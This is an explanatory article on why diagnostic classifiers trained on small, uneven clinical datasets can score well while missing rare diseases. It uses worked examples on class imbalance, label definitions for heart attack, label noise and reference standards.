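# Reliability of diagnostic classifiers trained on small and uneven clinical datasets

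## What a diagnostic classifier does and how its errors are counted

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes a patient's data and returns a disease class, such as healthy or diseased, or one kind of tumour or another. Usually it gives a probability for each class, and a doctor or a fixed rule turns the probabilities into a decision. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, describe numerous such programs that American regulators have approved and hospitals use routinely, as well as software on consumer wearables that checks the heart's rhythm.

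Diagnostic classifiers are usually weakest on diseases with few patients in the data. A classifier can be right about more than nine patients in ten and still miss most of those with the rarest disease it should recognise, because those patients make up so little of the overall score.

### What goes in, and how the program learns

Almost anything a hospital records can serve as input. In cardiology, Basile and colleagues sort inputs into tables (laboratory values, registry entries); signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity; images from ultrasound, CT and magnetic resonance; and free text such as discharge summaries. The classifier in *Machine learning model based on routine blood and biochemical parameters* uses ordinary blood tests to look for diabetic kidney disease. Classifiers for skin lesions use photographs taken through a dermatoscope,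 a lit magnifier that doctors hold against the skin. The range is wider still for rare childhood diseases. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies. Of these, 25 used health records or other clinical text, 17 used photographs of faces (some genetic syndromes change facial features), 14 used laboratory or similar chemical measurements, and only two used physiological signals.

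In the 1960s, early programs for reading ECGs followed rules that people had written for assigning a diagnosis based on the tracing's features. A modern classifier learns from examples instead. Its developers collect patient records and attach a diagnosis, called the label, to each. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until further changes barely improve the match between its outputs and the labels.

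This can work surprisingly well. Basile and colleagues describe a network trained on nearly 650,000 ECGs that learned to identify people with atrial fibrillation, an intermittent irregular heart rhythm, from tracings taken while their hearts were beating normally. But the algorithm cannot distinguish medically meaningful patterns from other patterns in the data. If it is trained to detect a heart muscle disease using scans from a single hospital, it may learn to recognise quirks of that hospital's scanner instead.

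A classifier may also memorise the patients it was trained on, which is called overfitting. The standard protection is to set some patients aside before training and test the model on them. According to Basile and colleagues, a common division puts about 70% of the data in a training set, 20% in a validation set for comparing settings, and 10% in a test set for the final measurement. (The name "validation set" is confusing, because external validation means testing the finished model on patients from another place, period or population.) Any such division is a problem in a small dataset, because the model can't learn from the patients in the test set. The test set may also be very small. If a disease has only 20 patients, a 10% test set contains two of them.

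### From a score to a diagnosis

The model outputs a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be to justify acting. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the real example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability before surgery that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a decision threshold of 10%, at or above which the surgeon plans the more extensive operation.

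Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model put 414 of the women with malignant tumours in the high-risk group (true positives) and missed 20 (false negatives). Of the 460 women with benign tumours, 296 fell below the threshold (true negatives) and 164 landed above it (false positives, or false alarms). These four counts make up a confusion table, from which most of the usual measures are calculated. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier identifies as having it, here 414 out of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it identifies as not having it, here 296 out of 460, or 64%.

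The 10% threshold for predicted risk of malignancy is low because a missed cancer is judged much worse than a needless operation. Van Calster and colleagues explain that it amounts to accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for every malignant tumour that gets the right one. Clinicians from different countries disagree about this trade-off, and the thresholds they consider reasonable range from 5% to 40%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cancers, although the model itself has not changed. A sensitivity is therefore of little use without the specificity and the threshold that produced them both. When a classifier has more than two classes, the simplest rule is to choose the one with the highest probability.

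### Why clinical data are small and uneven

A dataset has class imbalance when some of its classes contain far more patients than others, which is normal in medicine. *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* (2026) sets the threshold at about three patients in the larger class for every one in the smaller. Real datasets can be far more uneven. *DDxBasis* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of medical image classifiers, includes a dataset of 171,374 bone marrow cells, photographed under the microscope and sorted by type. Its largest class has 29,424 images and its smallest has eight.

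Part of the reason is that some diseases are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Rare Diseases* cites the European Medicines Agency's definition of a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 5 people in 10,000. A region of a million inhabitants therefore has fewer than 500 patients with any one rare disease, spread across its hospitals and clinics. Together, though, rare diseases affect more than 300 million people worldwide.

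A class can also be rare in a dataset when the disease is not rare in the population. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, released 10,015 skin images because small datasets with little variety were holding back the training of classifiers. According to *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles*, 6,705 of those images show ordinary moles, 1,113 show melanoma and 115 show dermatofibroma, a harmless and fairly common skin nodule. That is about 58 images of moles for each image of dermatofibroma. The number of images of a condition depends on which patients doctors photograph and which pictures they keep, and only loosely on how many people have the condition.

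Labels are expensive too. A qualified person has to review every record, and often more than one does so that they can settle disagreements. *S-Chain* (2025), a collection of 12,000 brain images, took an estimated 600 hours of annotation by three doctors. Paying for more labels mostly adds examples of common conditions unless the collectors look for rare cases, which may not be available. *MammoExpert* (2026), a mammography dataset, is uneven because it drew on publicly released images, which seldom include the rare kinds of breast lesion.

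Hospitals could build larger datasets by pooling their patients' data, but privacy laws restrict this. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the American HIPAA rules, the European GDPR and China's data protection laws among the restrictions on sharing between institutions. Much of the data therefore comes from single centres. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 public collections of abdominal scans, and its tables list a single centre for 24 of them. Pooling also adds less data than it appears to when the same patients are included repeatedly. Only 23,746 of the 47,049 scans in the 45 collections were original.

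When a dataset comes from a single place, that place is often a specialist hospital, which raises the proportion of patients with serious disease. Patients reach such hospitals because another doctor already suspected something serious. Nearly half of the women in the ADNEX test had a malignant tumour, since all of them were awaiting surgery. The share would be lower among women who see a family doctor about abdominal pain. The abdominal scans in the review by Danaei and colleagues are heavily weighted towards cancer and include few common inflammatory and vascular diseases. Zhao and colleagues likewise find that data on rare childhood diseases tend to be scarce, uneven and concentrated in specialist centres.

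### Counting the errors on 1,000 patients

An invented dataset has 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are healthy, 80 have a more common disease and 20 have a rare one. The developers train a classifier on 800 of them and test it on the other 200, keeping the same proportions, so the test set has 180 healthy people, 16 with the more common disease and 4 with the rare one. Each row of the confusion table covers one of these three groups and shows how many of its patients the classifier assigned to each category.

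| True diagnosis | Test patients | Called healthy | Called commoner disease | Called rare disease | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 180 | 176 | 3 | 1 | 97.8% |
| Commoner disease | 16 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 75.0% |
| Rare disease | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the classifier diagnoses correctly. Here that is 176 + 12 + 1 = 189 out of 200, or 94.5%.

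A classifier that labelled everyone healthy would be right about all 180 healthy people and wrong about everyone else, for an accuracy of 90%. The trained classifier gets only nine more patients right, because it correctly diagnoses 13 sick people but misdiagnoses four healthy ones. Accuracy gives equal weight to finding a sick person and misdiagnosing a healthy one. It would also barely change if the classifier missed every case of the rare disease. With all four of those patients wrong, accuracy would fall from 94.5% to 94.0%.

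Ordinary training can produce a classifier that gives nearly every patient the same answer. *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* gives the example of chest X-rays, where normal images so outnumber those with rare diseases that a model may call every image normal. On the skin images above, answering "mole" every time would be 67% accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the more uneven the classes, the easier it is to score well by putting everybody in the low-risk group. The checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) says that developers should not use accuracy at all when the imbalance is substantial, and that they should examine performance on rare events separately.

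Calculating sensitivity separately for each disease reveals the problem. The classifier finds 12 of the 16 patients with the more common disease, or 75%, and one of the four with the rare disease, or 25%. A different result for a single patient could have changed the rare-disease figure to 0% or 50%. When there are several classes, specificity for one disease is calculated from everyone without that disease, including people who have a different one. For the rare disease, this group consists of 196 test patients, of whom 180 are healthy and 16 have the more common disease. The classifier wrongly gave two of them the rare diagnosis, so the specificity is 194 out of 196, or 99.0%.

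Balanced accuracy summarizes performance in one number without letting the healthy majority dominate the result. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image classifiers, defines it as the unweighted average of the sensitivities of all classes, including "healthy". In the example that is (97.8 + 75.0 + 25.0) / 3 = 65.9%. A classifier that labels everyone healthy gets (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33.3%, no better than guessing among three classes. When there are only two classes, the sensitivity for "healthy" equals the specificity for the disease, which is why many papers define balanced accuracy as the average of sensitivity and specificity.

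Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that balanced accuracy can be very high for a model that produces many false positives, when the classes are uneven enough. For example, if 1,000 people, ten of whom have a disease, take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its balanced accuracy is 90%. The test finds nine of the ten, but it also flags 99 people who don't have the disease. The invented classifier has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its specificity is 99.0%, but only one of the three patients it labelled with the rare disease has it.

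Nor is a test with four patients a caricature. Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise Parkinson's disease from motion sensors that people wore while walking. The test set held 15 people, four of them with the disease. Specificity was 94.5%, sensitivity 33.3% and balanced accuracy 63.9%, remarkably near the invented figures. (Four patients cannot yield a third, so the percentages presumably count walks and not people; the dataset has 1,356 walks by 260 participants.)

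### Three questions to ask

The reliability of a score like 94.5% depends on whether the labels are right, whether there were enough patients with each disease, and whether the tests could have exposed a failure.

A diagnostic classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, which are the diagnoses in the records, including any mistakes. Tests usually count its errors by comparing its output with diagnoses of the same kind.

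The number of patients with a disease affects both how well a classifier can learn to recognize it and how reliably its performance can be judged. In the invented dataset, the developers had 16 people with the rare disease to train the classifier on and four to test it on. A paper's title would mention the total of 1,000 people, which doesn't determine either number.

Sadeghsalehi's study tested a second classifier, for arthritis of the hip, in a way that could not have revealed an important flaw. The classifier identified both patients with the disease in its test set. It drew 71% of its weight from the sensor on the right foot and 0.1% from the one on the left, because all 15 patients in the dataset with arthritis in only one hip had it on the right. The test patients came from the same dataset, so a classifier that relied on the right foot could score perfectly, and the result would not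 show whether it could detect arthritis in the left hip alone.

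## Checking what the diagnostic labels stand for

A diagnostic label usually records a clinical category, which is a diagnosis based on symptoms, agreed criteria, an administrative code or a doctor's judgement. Less often it is a mechanism label, which records the physical cause, such as a blocked artery that a cardiologist saw on an angiogram (an X-ray film of the heart's arteries as dye runs through them). Training works the same way with both, so developers have to find out which kind they have before training. A classifier can reproduce a clinical category perfectly and still be wrong about what is happening in the patient's body.

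### One heart attack, two labels

In a heart attack (myocardial infarction), part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood. The most urgent kind follows a sudden, complete blockage of a coronary artery, because the muscle beyond the blockage keeps dying until a cardiologist reopens the vessel. Doctors can't see the artery from the bedside, so they look at the ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity from several views called leads. If part of the tracing, the ST segment, is raised enough in neighbouring leads, they diagnose a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) and send the patient straight to the catheterisation laboratory. If blood tests show heart damage but the ST segment isn't raised enough, they diagnose an NSTEMI, and the angiogram may wait for hours or until the next working day.

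STEMI therefore refers to a pattern on a tracing. The blocked artery is called an occlusion myocardial infarction ("occlusion" from here on), and the pattern and the occlusion often occur separately. In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) studied 24,511 patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain, and classed 467 of them as having an occlusion. The hospitals had coded 199 of those 467 as STEMI, 206 as NSTEMI and 62 as a heart attack of unspecified type. So they coded the same mechanism as STEMI and NSTEMI almost equally often, although doctors treat NSTEMI as far less urgent.

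The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, as 29% of the patients with a STEMI code in the same hospitals had no occlusion. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* covers 2,523 American patients for whom doctors had called out the catheterisation team on suspicion of STEMI. In this group, 82.3% had a heart attack with an identifiable culprit artery, 12.4% had a heart attack without one, and 5.3% had no heart attack. A classifier trained on the Swedish codes would be marked correct for putting 206 people with a blocked artery in the slower queue.

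Several groups have trained models on occlusions instead. Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model*, developed a model with 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients and tested it on 2,222 others in Belgium and the United States. The model had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 93.7%, while physicians who applied the STEMI criteria to the same tracings had a sensitivity of 32.5% and a specificity of 97.7%. This comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the model also raised more false alarms. But when its decision threshold was adjusted to give a specificity of 97.5%, its sensitivity was still 65.8%, about twice that of the criteria.

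Lindow and colleagues tested a commercial version of this model, called Queen of Hearts, on their Swedish patients and found a sensitivity of only 52% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 23% and 98% for the STEMI criteria. Ambulance crews in that region take patients with a plain STEMI directly to the heart unit, so the easiest cases never reached the emergency departments in the study. Three of the nine authors hold shares in the company that sells the model, and company staff ran the software without knowing the diagnoses. In Portugal, Andrade and colleagues also found a lower sensitivity than the original result, 58.9%, in *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026).

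*Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses 73 measurements from ambulance ECGs. On 3,287 patients from two other American sites, it reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 98%. These figures look better than any of those above, but they belong to different thresholds. The model sorts patients into low, intermediate and high risk, and the 98% counts only the high-risk group as positive. From the shares in the paper, that group held about 90 of the 209 occlusions, a sensitivity of roughly 43%. Counting the intermediate group as positive too raises sensitivity to 86% but lowers specificity to about 73%. The clinicians who read the same tracings fell between these two thresholds, with a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 93%. The model ranked patients better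 overall, with an AUROC (the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it) of 0.87 against 0.80 for the clinicians.

In the largest of these projects, *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, the Swedish team of Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 540,372 emergency ECGs, of which only 1,583 came from patients with an occlusion. The model reached a sensitivity of 87% at a specificity of 95%. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2025) is much smaller, covering 304 patients whom doctors had already placed on the STEMI pathway.

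| Study | Patients in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Comparison on the same patients (sensitivity, specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | 2,222 with a suspected acute coronary problem | 80.6% | 93.7% | STEMI criteria: 32.5%, 97.7% |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24,511 with chest pain, plain STEMI mostly gone | 52% | 99% | STEMI criteria: 23%, 98% |
| Al-Zaiti and colleagues, lower threshold | 3,287 ambulance patients, recognised STEMI removed | 86% | about 73% | Clinicians: 58%, 93% |
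| Al-Zaiti and colleagues, higher threshold | the same 3,287 | about 43% | 98% | Clinicians: 58%, 93% |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Emergency patients with an ECG | 87% | 95% | – |
| *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* | 304 already on the STEMI pathway | 89.2% | 72.9% | STEMI criteria: sensitivity 68.3% |

Much of the spread in results comes from differences in who was tested. Doctors were already concerned about every patient on the STEMI pathway, so those without an occlusion look much like those with one, which lowers specificity. But wherever the table includes the STEMI criteria, they miss far more occlusions than the model does.

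The most interesting evidence that the training label matters is an unexpected result from Gustafsson and colleagues. The Swedish model recognised the STEMI labels in CODE-II better than a model trained on CODE-II itself. CODE-II is a Brazilian collection of ECGs from about 2.1 million people, and its STEMI labels come from reading the tracings, without confirmation by angiogram. Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that a model trained on human labels can at best match the best human readers, while one trained on outcome labels can exceed them. One comparison is limited support for this conclusion, since the two models also learned from different patients. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because a model usually does worse when used in another country.

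### A blocked artery needs a definition too

The mechanism label depends on how occlusion is defined. Cardiologists grade the flow past a narrowing on a scale called TIMI, from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). Herman and colleagues counted an occlusion when the flow in the culprit artery was 0 or 1, or when it was 2 or 3 and doctors had urgently reopened the vessel. This gave 489 occlusions among 2,263 hospital contacts. They then scored the same model outputs, from the same ECGs, against four other definitions. The strictest counted only flow of 0 or 1, which left about 280 occlusions. Under that definition, sensitivity rose to 87.5%, specificity fell to 86.9%, and the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) fell from 78% to 48.5%.

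Under the broad definition, the label also depends partly on doctors' decisions. Whether a patient with reasonable flow is labelled as having an occlusion depends on whether someone chose to operate urgently, and that person looked at the ECG, among other things, when deciding.

Lindow and colleagues had to define occlusion even more pragmatically. Of their 467 occlusions, 252 were recorded as complete blockages in the national angiography register. Another 170 had a narrowing that doctors treated, together with a large rise in troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. About 25 never had an angiogram and were included because of their troponin alone. So a little over half of the occlusions were documented as complete blockages. This is a defensible way to build a label, and the comparison between the model and the criteria is probably still valid, since both were judged against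 the same reference standard. But the 52% sensitivity for occlusion is specific to this definition.

### Labels that the model can rebuild from its inputs

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs in response to infection, and no single test can diagnose it. Under an expert consensus definition, doctors score the lungs, blood, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from routine measurements such as blood pressure, platelet count, bilirubin and creatinine. A patient with a suspected infection counts as having sepsis if the score rises by two points or more.

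If developers compute their labels with that rule and then give the model the same measurements as inputs, the model only has to learn the scoring table. A flexible model will do this almost perfectly, and it will do equally well on a test set built the same way, so a high test score is not evidence that it can recognise sepsis. The model can fail completely on a ward where nobody has measured bilirubin that day, because it cannot compute the sum.

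When a diagnostic label is defined by some of the classifier's own inputs, the problem is easy to miss because no record has leaked from the test set into training. Developers can avoid it by writing down the rule behind the label and removing every input that appears in it. If the rule is undocumented, they can train a very small decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no questions) on a handful of inputs. If the tree reproduces the labels almost without error, the label is probably made of those inputs, and the developers can drop them, retrain, and measure the remaining performance. Predicting sepsis several hours before the defining measurements exist is a fair task, as long as the inputs come from those earlier hours.

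STEMI labels have a milder version of the same problem. The criteria are heights in millimetres on the ECG, which is also the model's input, so a classifier trained on labels that strictly follow the criteria can at best learn to measure those heights very well. Mechanism labels can also have traces of the problem. Lindow and colleagues classed 15 of their 467 occlusions from the ECG because the patients had died within three days without an angiogram, though 15 is too few to change their result much. Herman and colleagues used both ECG experts and angiograms to adjudicate their training data, which would tend to bias the model towards what those experts can already see.

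### Labels that record a hospital's habits

Diagnosis codes are convenient labels because hospitals already record them. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, checked how well the codes match laboratory results for seven conditions that a blood test can diagnose, including anaemia, high potassium and acute kidney injury. They compared 59,298 admissions at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 children's admissions and 159,985 adult admissions at Stanford in California.

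For each of the seven diagnoses, children's admissions at Stanford were more likely to carry the code than those in Toronto. The odds were 2.2 times as high for neutropenia (a shortage of one type of white blood cell) and 18.4 times as high for high potassium. The blood test results were much more alike, so the hospitals differed mainly in how often staff recorded the diagnosis, perhaps because American hospitals bill by code.

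Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 children, and 100 at each have high potassium. Staff at the first hospital code 50 of them and staff at the second code five, so the odds ratio for receiving the code is about 10.5. At the second hospital, 95 sick children enter the training data as healthy. A model trained there learns whatever distinguishes the five coded children, which may be that they were in intensive care or had a doctor who was careful about paperwork. It will therefore predict which children get coded, but it will appear accurate if the developers test it on records from the same hospital.

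Labels can be accurate and still record something other than what doctors need to predict, a problem that Tal (2023) describes in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. More accurate labels would not fix it. Tal's main example is from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues were predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. One of the algorithms learned that asthma lowers the risk. The deaths were counted correctly, and patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors knew they were vulnerable and often took them straight into intensive care. The doctors wanted to know who would die if everybody got the same care, but the labels recorded who died under the care they actually got. A hospital that used the prediction to decide admissions would have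 sent home the people whom early treatment was saving.

Tal uses the term "target specification bias" for a mismatch between the variable the labels capture and the variable decision-makers have in mind. In diagnosis, for example, biopsy is an excellent reference standard for skin cancer, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so early cancers in Black patients are scarce among the biopsies. A model that matches biopsy results will also reproduce that pattern. Tal suggests that designers ask what the labels reflect, what they were meant to reflect, and how that differs from what the model's users want to know.

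Heart attack labels based on an angiogram reflect the state of the artery when the cardiologist filmed it, but the emergency doctor wants to know whether the artery is blocked when the ECG is recorded. Among Herman and colleagues' test patients who had an angiogram, the median delay was 13.4 hours. Arteries often reopen in the meantime, by themselves or with drugs, so some patients whose artery was shut at the time of the ECG have reasonable flow on film. Herman and colleagues therefore added urgent treatment to their definition, and Lindow and colleagues used troponin, to infer the artery's earlier state, which nobody had observed.

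Tal argues that counterfactuals matter even if a model is only meant to reproduce patterns in its data, because doctors will read its accuracy figure as accuracy about the disease. That seems right, though Tal's proposal is hard to carry out in full. No dataset contains the deaths that would have happened under equal care, so estimating how they differ from the recorded deaths takes assumptions that can themselves be wrong. Noting the difference takes little effort, however, and in the pneumonia case a conversation with the physicians was enough to find it.

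### Subtypes inside a broad label

A label can be correct for every patient and still be too coarse. In the invented test set of 200 patients, 16 had the more common disease and the classifier found 12 of them. If two of the 16 had a fast-moving, dangerous form, the classifier could miss both and its sensitivity would still be 75%. Researchers call this hidden stratification. It goes unnoticed because the evaluation doesn't report results for the subtype separately. A subtype tends to be hardest to learn when it is rare and unlike the rest of its class.

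The Swedish results contain an example of this. Of the 467 patients with an occlusion, 360 did not meet the STEMI criteria, and Queen of Hearts flagged 143 of those (40%). By subtraction, 107 did meet the criteria, and it flagged 100 of them (93%). The overall sensitivity of 52% obscures this difference. The patients who did not meet the criteria are also the ones who need the model, because a doctor can spot most of the others from the raised ST segment. Herman and colleagues found a gap in the same direction, with a sensitivity of 93.3% on ECGs that showed a STEMI and 67.6% on those that did not. In a small Brazilian test set, Gustafsson and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.96 for occlusions with ST elevation and 0.82 for those without.

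"Healthy" or "no infarction" is often the coarsest label in a dataset. An earlier version of the Swedish model repeatedly mistook perimyocarditis, an inflammation of the heart and the sac around it, for STEMI. Gustafsson and colleagues then split their control group into people with and without perimyocarditis, so that the model had to learn the difference and they could check whether it had. The model still sometimes confuses the two conditions.

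Splitting a diagnosis into subtypes leaves fewer cases of each. Gustafsson and colleagues divided heart attacks by ST elevation, occlusion and artery, and had only 359 ECGs for occlusions of the left circumflex artery across training, validation and test data. Their model was poor at telling these from occlusions of the right coronary artery, and they suspect that more cases would help. Doctors also find that distinction hard. When a subtype has too few cases to train on, developers can usually still record it beside the broad label and count its errors separately.

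### What a 2% error rate does to a rare class

Plain mistakes in the labels do the most damage where the class is small. In the invented dataset of 1,000 patients, 20 truly have the rare disease. Suppose the labellers identified all 20 but also wrongly gave the rare diagnosis to 2% of the other 980 patients, or about 20 people. The dataset would then have about 40 labelled cases of the disease, and about half of them would be false.

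A perfect classifier would identify only the 20 people in that dataset who have the disease. Because the labels mark 40 people as having it, the classifier's measured sensitivity would be about 50%, while its specificity and positive predictive value would both be 100%. It would appear to miss half the patients. A classifier that had learned to reproduce the labels, including the errors, would score 100% on all three measures, even though half the people it classified as sick would be well.

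In general, if *p* is the share of patients who truly have the disease and *e* is the share of the others who wrongly carry its label, the apparent sensitivity of a perfect classifier is *p* / (*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)). Keeping *e* at 2%:

| True cases in 1,000 patients | False cases | Share of labelled cases that are false | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.0 | 2% | 98% |
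| 200 | 16.0 | 7% | 93% |
| 80 | 18.4 | 19% | 81% |
| 20 | 19.6 | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | 19.9 | 80% | 20% |

The number of false cases hardly changes from row to row, because it depends on the healthy majority. As the number of true cases shrinks, the false cases produced by the same 2% error rate grow from a small share of the class to most of it. In a very large dataset, a far smaller error rate is enough to have this effect. CODE-II has 2,735 STEMI labels among its 2.1 million people. If readers had wrongly marked just one in a thousand of the people without STEMI, about 2,090 of those labels would be false.

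Leaving true cases unlabelled lowers the perfect classifier's measured positive predictive value rather than its sensitivity. If five of the 20 true cases had no label, the classifier would find all 15 labelled ones, for a sensitivity of 100%, but the other five would count as false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 75%.

Random and consistent labeling errors affect the measured score differently. Random errors are hard to learn, so they mainly make training noisier and lower the score. A classifier can learn a consistent error, such as one clinic coding every doubtful case the same way, as easily as a real symptom, and its score rises because the test labels contain the same error. A low score on a rare class may therefore come from bad labels rather than a bad classifier, and a high score may come from a classifier that repeats the errors in the labels. Testing more patients from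 the same source will not show which is the case.

### Models that feed on their own output

Labels can carry an older program's errors into a newer one. Gustafsson and colleagues identified patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring that distorts the ECG, mostly from diagnosis records and an older neural network trained on Brazilian ECGs. Their new model recognised the block excellently in CODE-II, but some of that agreement may be inherited, because CODE-II comes from the same Brazilian telehealth network that supplied the older model's training data. The new model also did well on a European collection with labels from elsewhere, which is reassuring. In the study by Al-Zaiti and colleagues, an older program affected which patients were included, because an automatic heart attack warning printed by the ECG machine was one of the grounds for exclusion.

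Once hospitals use a model, its output affects who gets the definitive test, and therefore how later patients are labelled. Suppose 100 people have a blocked artery without ST elevation, and the model flags 40 of them, the rate in the Swedish study. Doctors send all 40 for an angiogram, but only 30 of the other 60, so the records show 70 occlusions. Checking the model against those records would give a sensitivity of 40 out of 70, or 57%, when it is really 40%. The remaining 30 people, all missed by the model, are recorded as "no occlusion". If the next model trains on those records, it learns to classify similar patients as healthy.

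A record of what the model displayed and when, kept with each diagnosis, at least lets later developers separate out the patients whose diagnoses the model may have influenced. Giving the definitive test to a small random sample of unflagged patients would be better, but this is rarely ethical when the test is invasive.

### Finding the errors, and what it costs

The easiest check is to have two people label the same records independently and see how often they agree. For a rare class, the raw percentage of agreement is as misleading as accuracy. If two readers each pick 5% of patients at random as cases, they will agree on 90.5% of patients on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

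Al-Zaiti and colleagues had two reviewers decide from the hospital records whether each patient had an occlusion, without seeing the ECG analyses. Their kappa was 0.771, which is conventionally considered substantial but can still leave many cases in dispute. For example, if two reviewers each identify 50 cases among 1,000 patients, a kappa of about 0.77 means that they agree on 39 cases and each identify 11 that the other rejected. They therefore disagree on 22 of the 61 patients identified as a case by at least one of them. In this study, as is usual, a third reviewer settled the disagreements. This gives every patient a final label but doesn't make the disputed cases any clearer, so it helps to mark them and count the classifier's errors on them separately.

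Expert adjudication, in which specialists review the whole record, is the next step up. It takes time, and even well-staffed projects limit its use. For practical reasons, Lindow and colleagues re-examined only the uncertain groups rather than all 1,323 angiography films. In a small dataset, the review is best focused on the rare class. In the example above, reading all 40 records labelled as cases would reveal the 20 false ones in an afternoon or two. Missed cases are much harder to find. If there are five true cases among 965 patients without the label, a random sample of 100 of those records has about a 58% chance of containing none of them. Searching where cases are likely to be makes more sense, for instance among patients with a suspicious blood test or a related code.

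Reviewing records on which the model and the labels disagree can uncover labelling errors. A cardiologist on Gustafsson and colleagues' team reviewed 20 such ECGs from CODE-II. Ten had no STEMI label although the model gave a probability above 0.9. All ten showed a raised ST segment, eight of them in a classic STEMI pattern, so most of these apparent false positives look like labelling errors. The other ten had the label although the model gave a probability below 0.1. Five of these showed a clear STEMI that the model had missed. However, the cardiologist knew the model's output while judging. In addition, correcting only the disagreements can turn the model's errors into successes but not the reverse, so its measured performance can only improve. A fair review includes records on which model and label agree, and hides the model's output from the reviewer.

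The strongest check is a different kind of reference standard, such as tissue under a microscope, an angiogram, or what happened to the patient later. Each of these exists only for some patients. In the Swedish chest-pain study, 10% had an angiogram. Gustafsson and colleagues required one within seven days for every heart attack they included. This excluded people with heart attacks who were never sent for one, probably many of the oldest and frailest. The controls in their Brazilian test set of 401 ECGs were emergency patients who had never had cardiac catheterization, so the set left out people who looked ill enough for an angiogram but turned out to have no occlusion. That should make the test easier, but the AUROC was still only 0.83, compared with at least 0.95 in the Swedish test data.

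For rare classes, an invasive test has the advantage of producing few false cases among the healthy majority, because a person who never had an angiogram can't be on record as having a blocked artery on one. Most of the remaining errors are missed cases among people who weren't tested. Later outcomes cover more people than invasive tests do, but they take months or years to collect, and treatment changes them, as it did for the patients with asthma.

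### When the clinical category is enough

Clinical categories can still be good labels, because doctors act on them. Guidelines, treatment trials and hospital pathways all use STEMI, so a program that recognises it sooner can help even if the category is a poor stand-in for a blocked artery. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (2026), a review, cites a randomised trial in which AI-assisted STEMI triage shortened the time from arrival to the reopening of the artery. There is less evidence of this kind for occlusion labels. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (2026) notes that Herman and colleagues' evaluation did not test whether using the model speeds up treatment or improves outcomes. A Turkish trial, DIFOCCULT-3, is intended to test this. According to *Bifascicular Block Associated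 With Myocardial Infarction*, it was to randomise 6,000 patients at 18 sites and compare deaths and readmissions after a year, with results due in 2026.

Many conditions also have no mechanism label to switch to. No scan or blood test settles whether someone has migraine, so clinicians have only the clinical criteria. Rohlfsen and Parsons (2025), in *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism*, question whether diseases have fixed essences to be discovered. They argue that AI is pushing medicine towards treating a diagnosis as a working name that comes from patterns in data. The five definitions of occlusion give this view some support, since even whether an artery counted as blocked depended on the definition used. But the patient's artery was either letting blood through or it wasn't, and the definitions disagreed mostly because nobody imaged it at the right moment.

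Huang and Lu (2026) argue in *Should Clinical Foundation Models Reason Through Disease Labels?* that large models trained on health records should reason over their own detailed representation of the patient and produce a named diagnosis only when a clinician, insurer or regulator needs one. They accept that a richer representation adds nothing if the label already contains everything that matters for the decision, and this is the most usable criterion for when a label is enough. They propose comparing reasoning through labels with reasoning over the richer representation in a leukaemia that doctors define by a single fused gene, using outcomes outside the coding system, such as treatment response and side effects.

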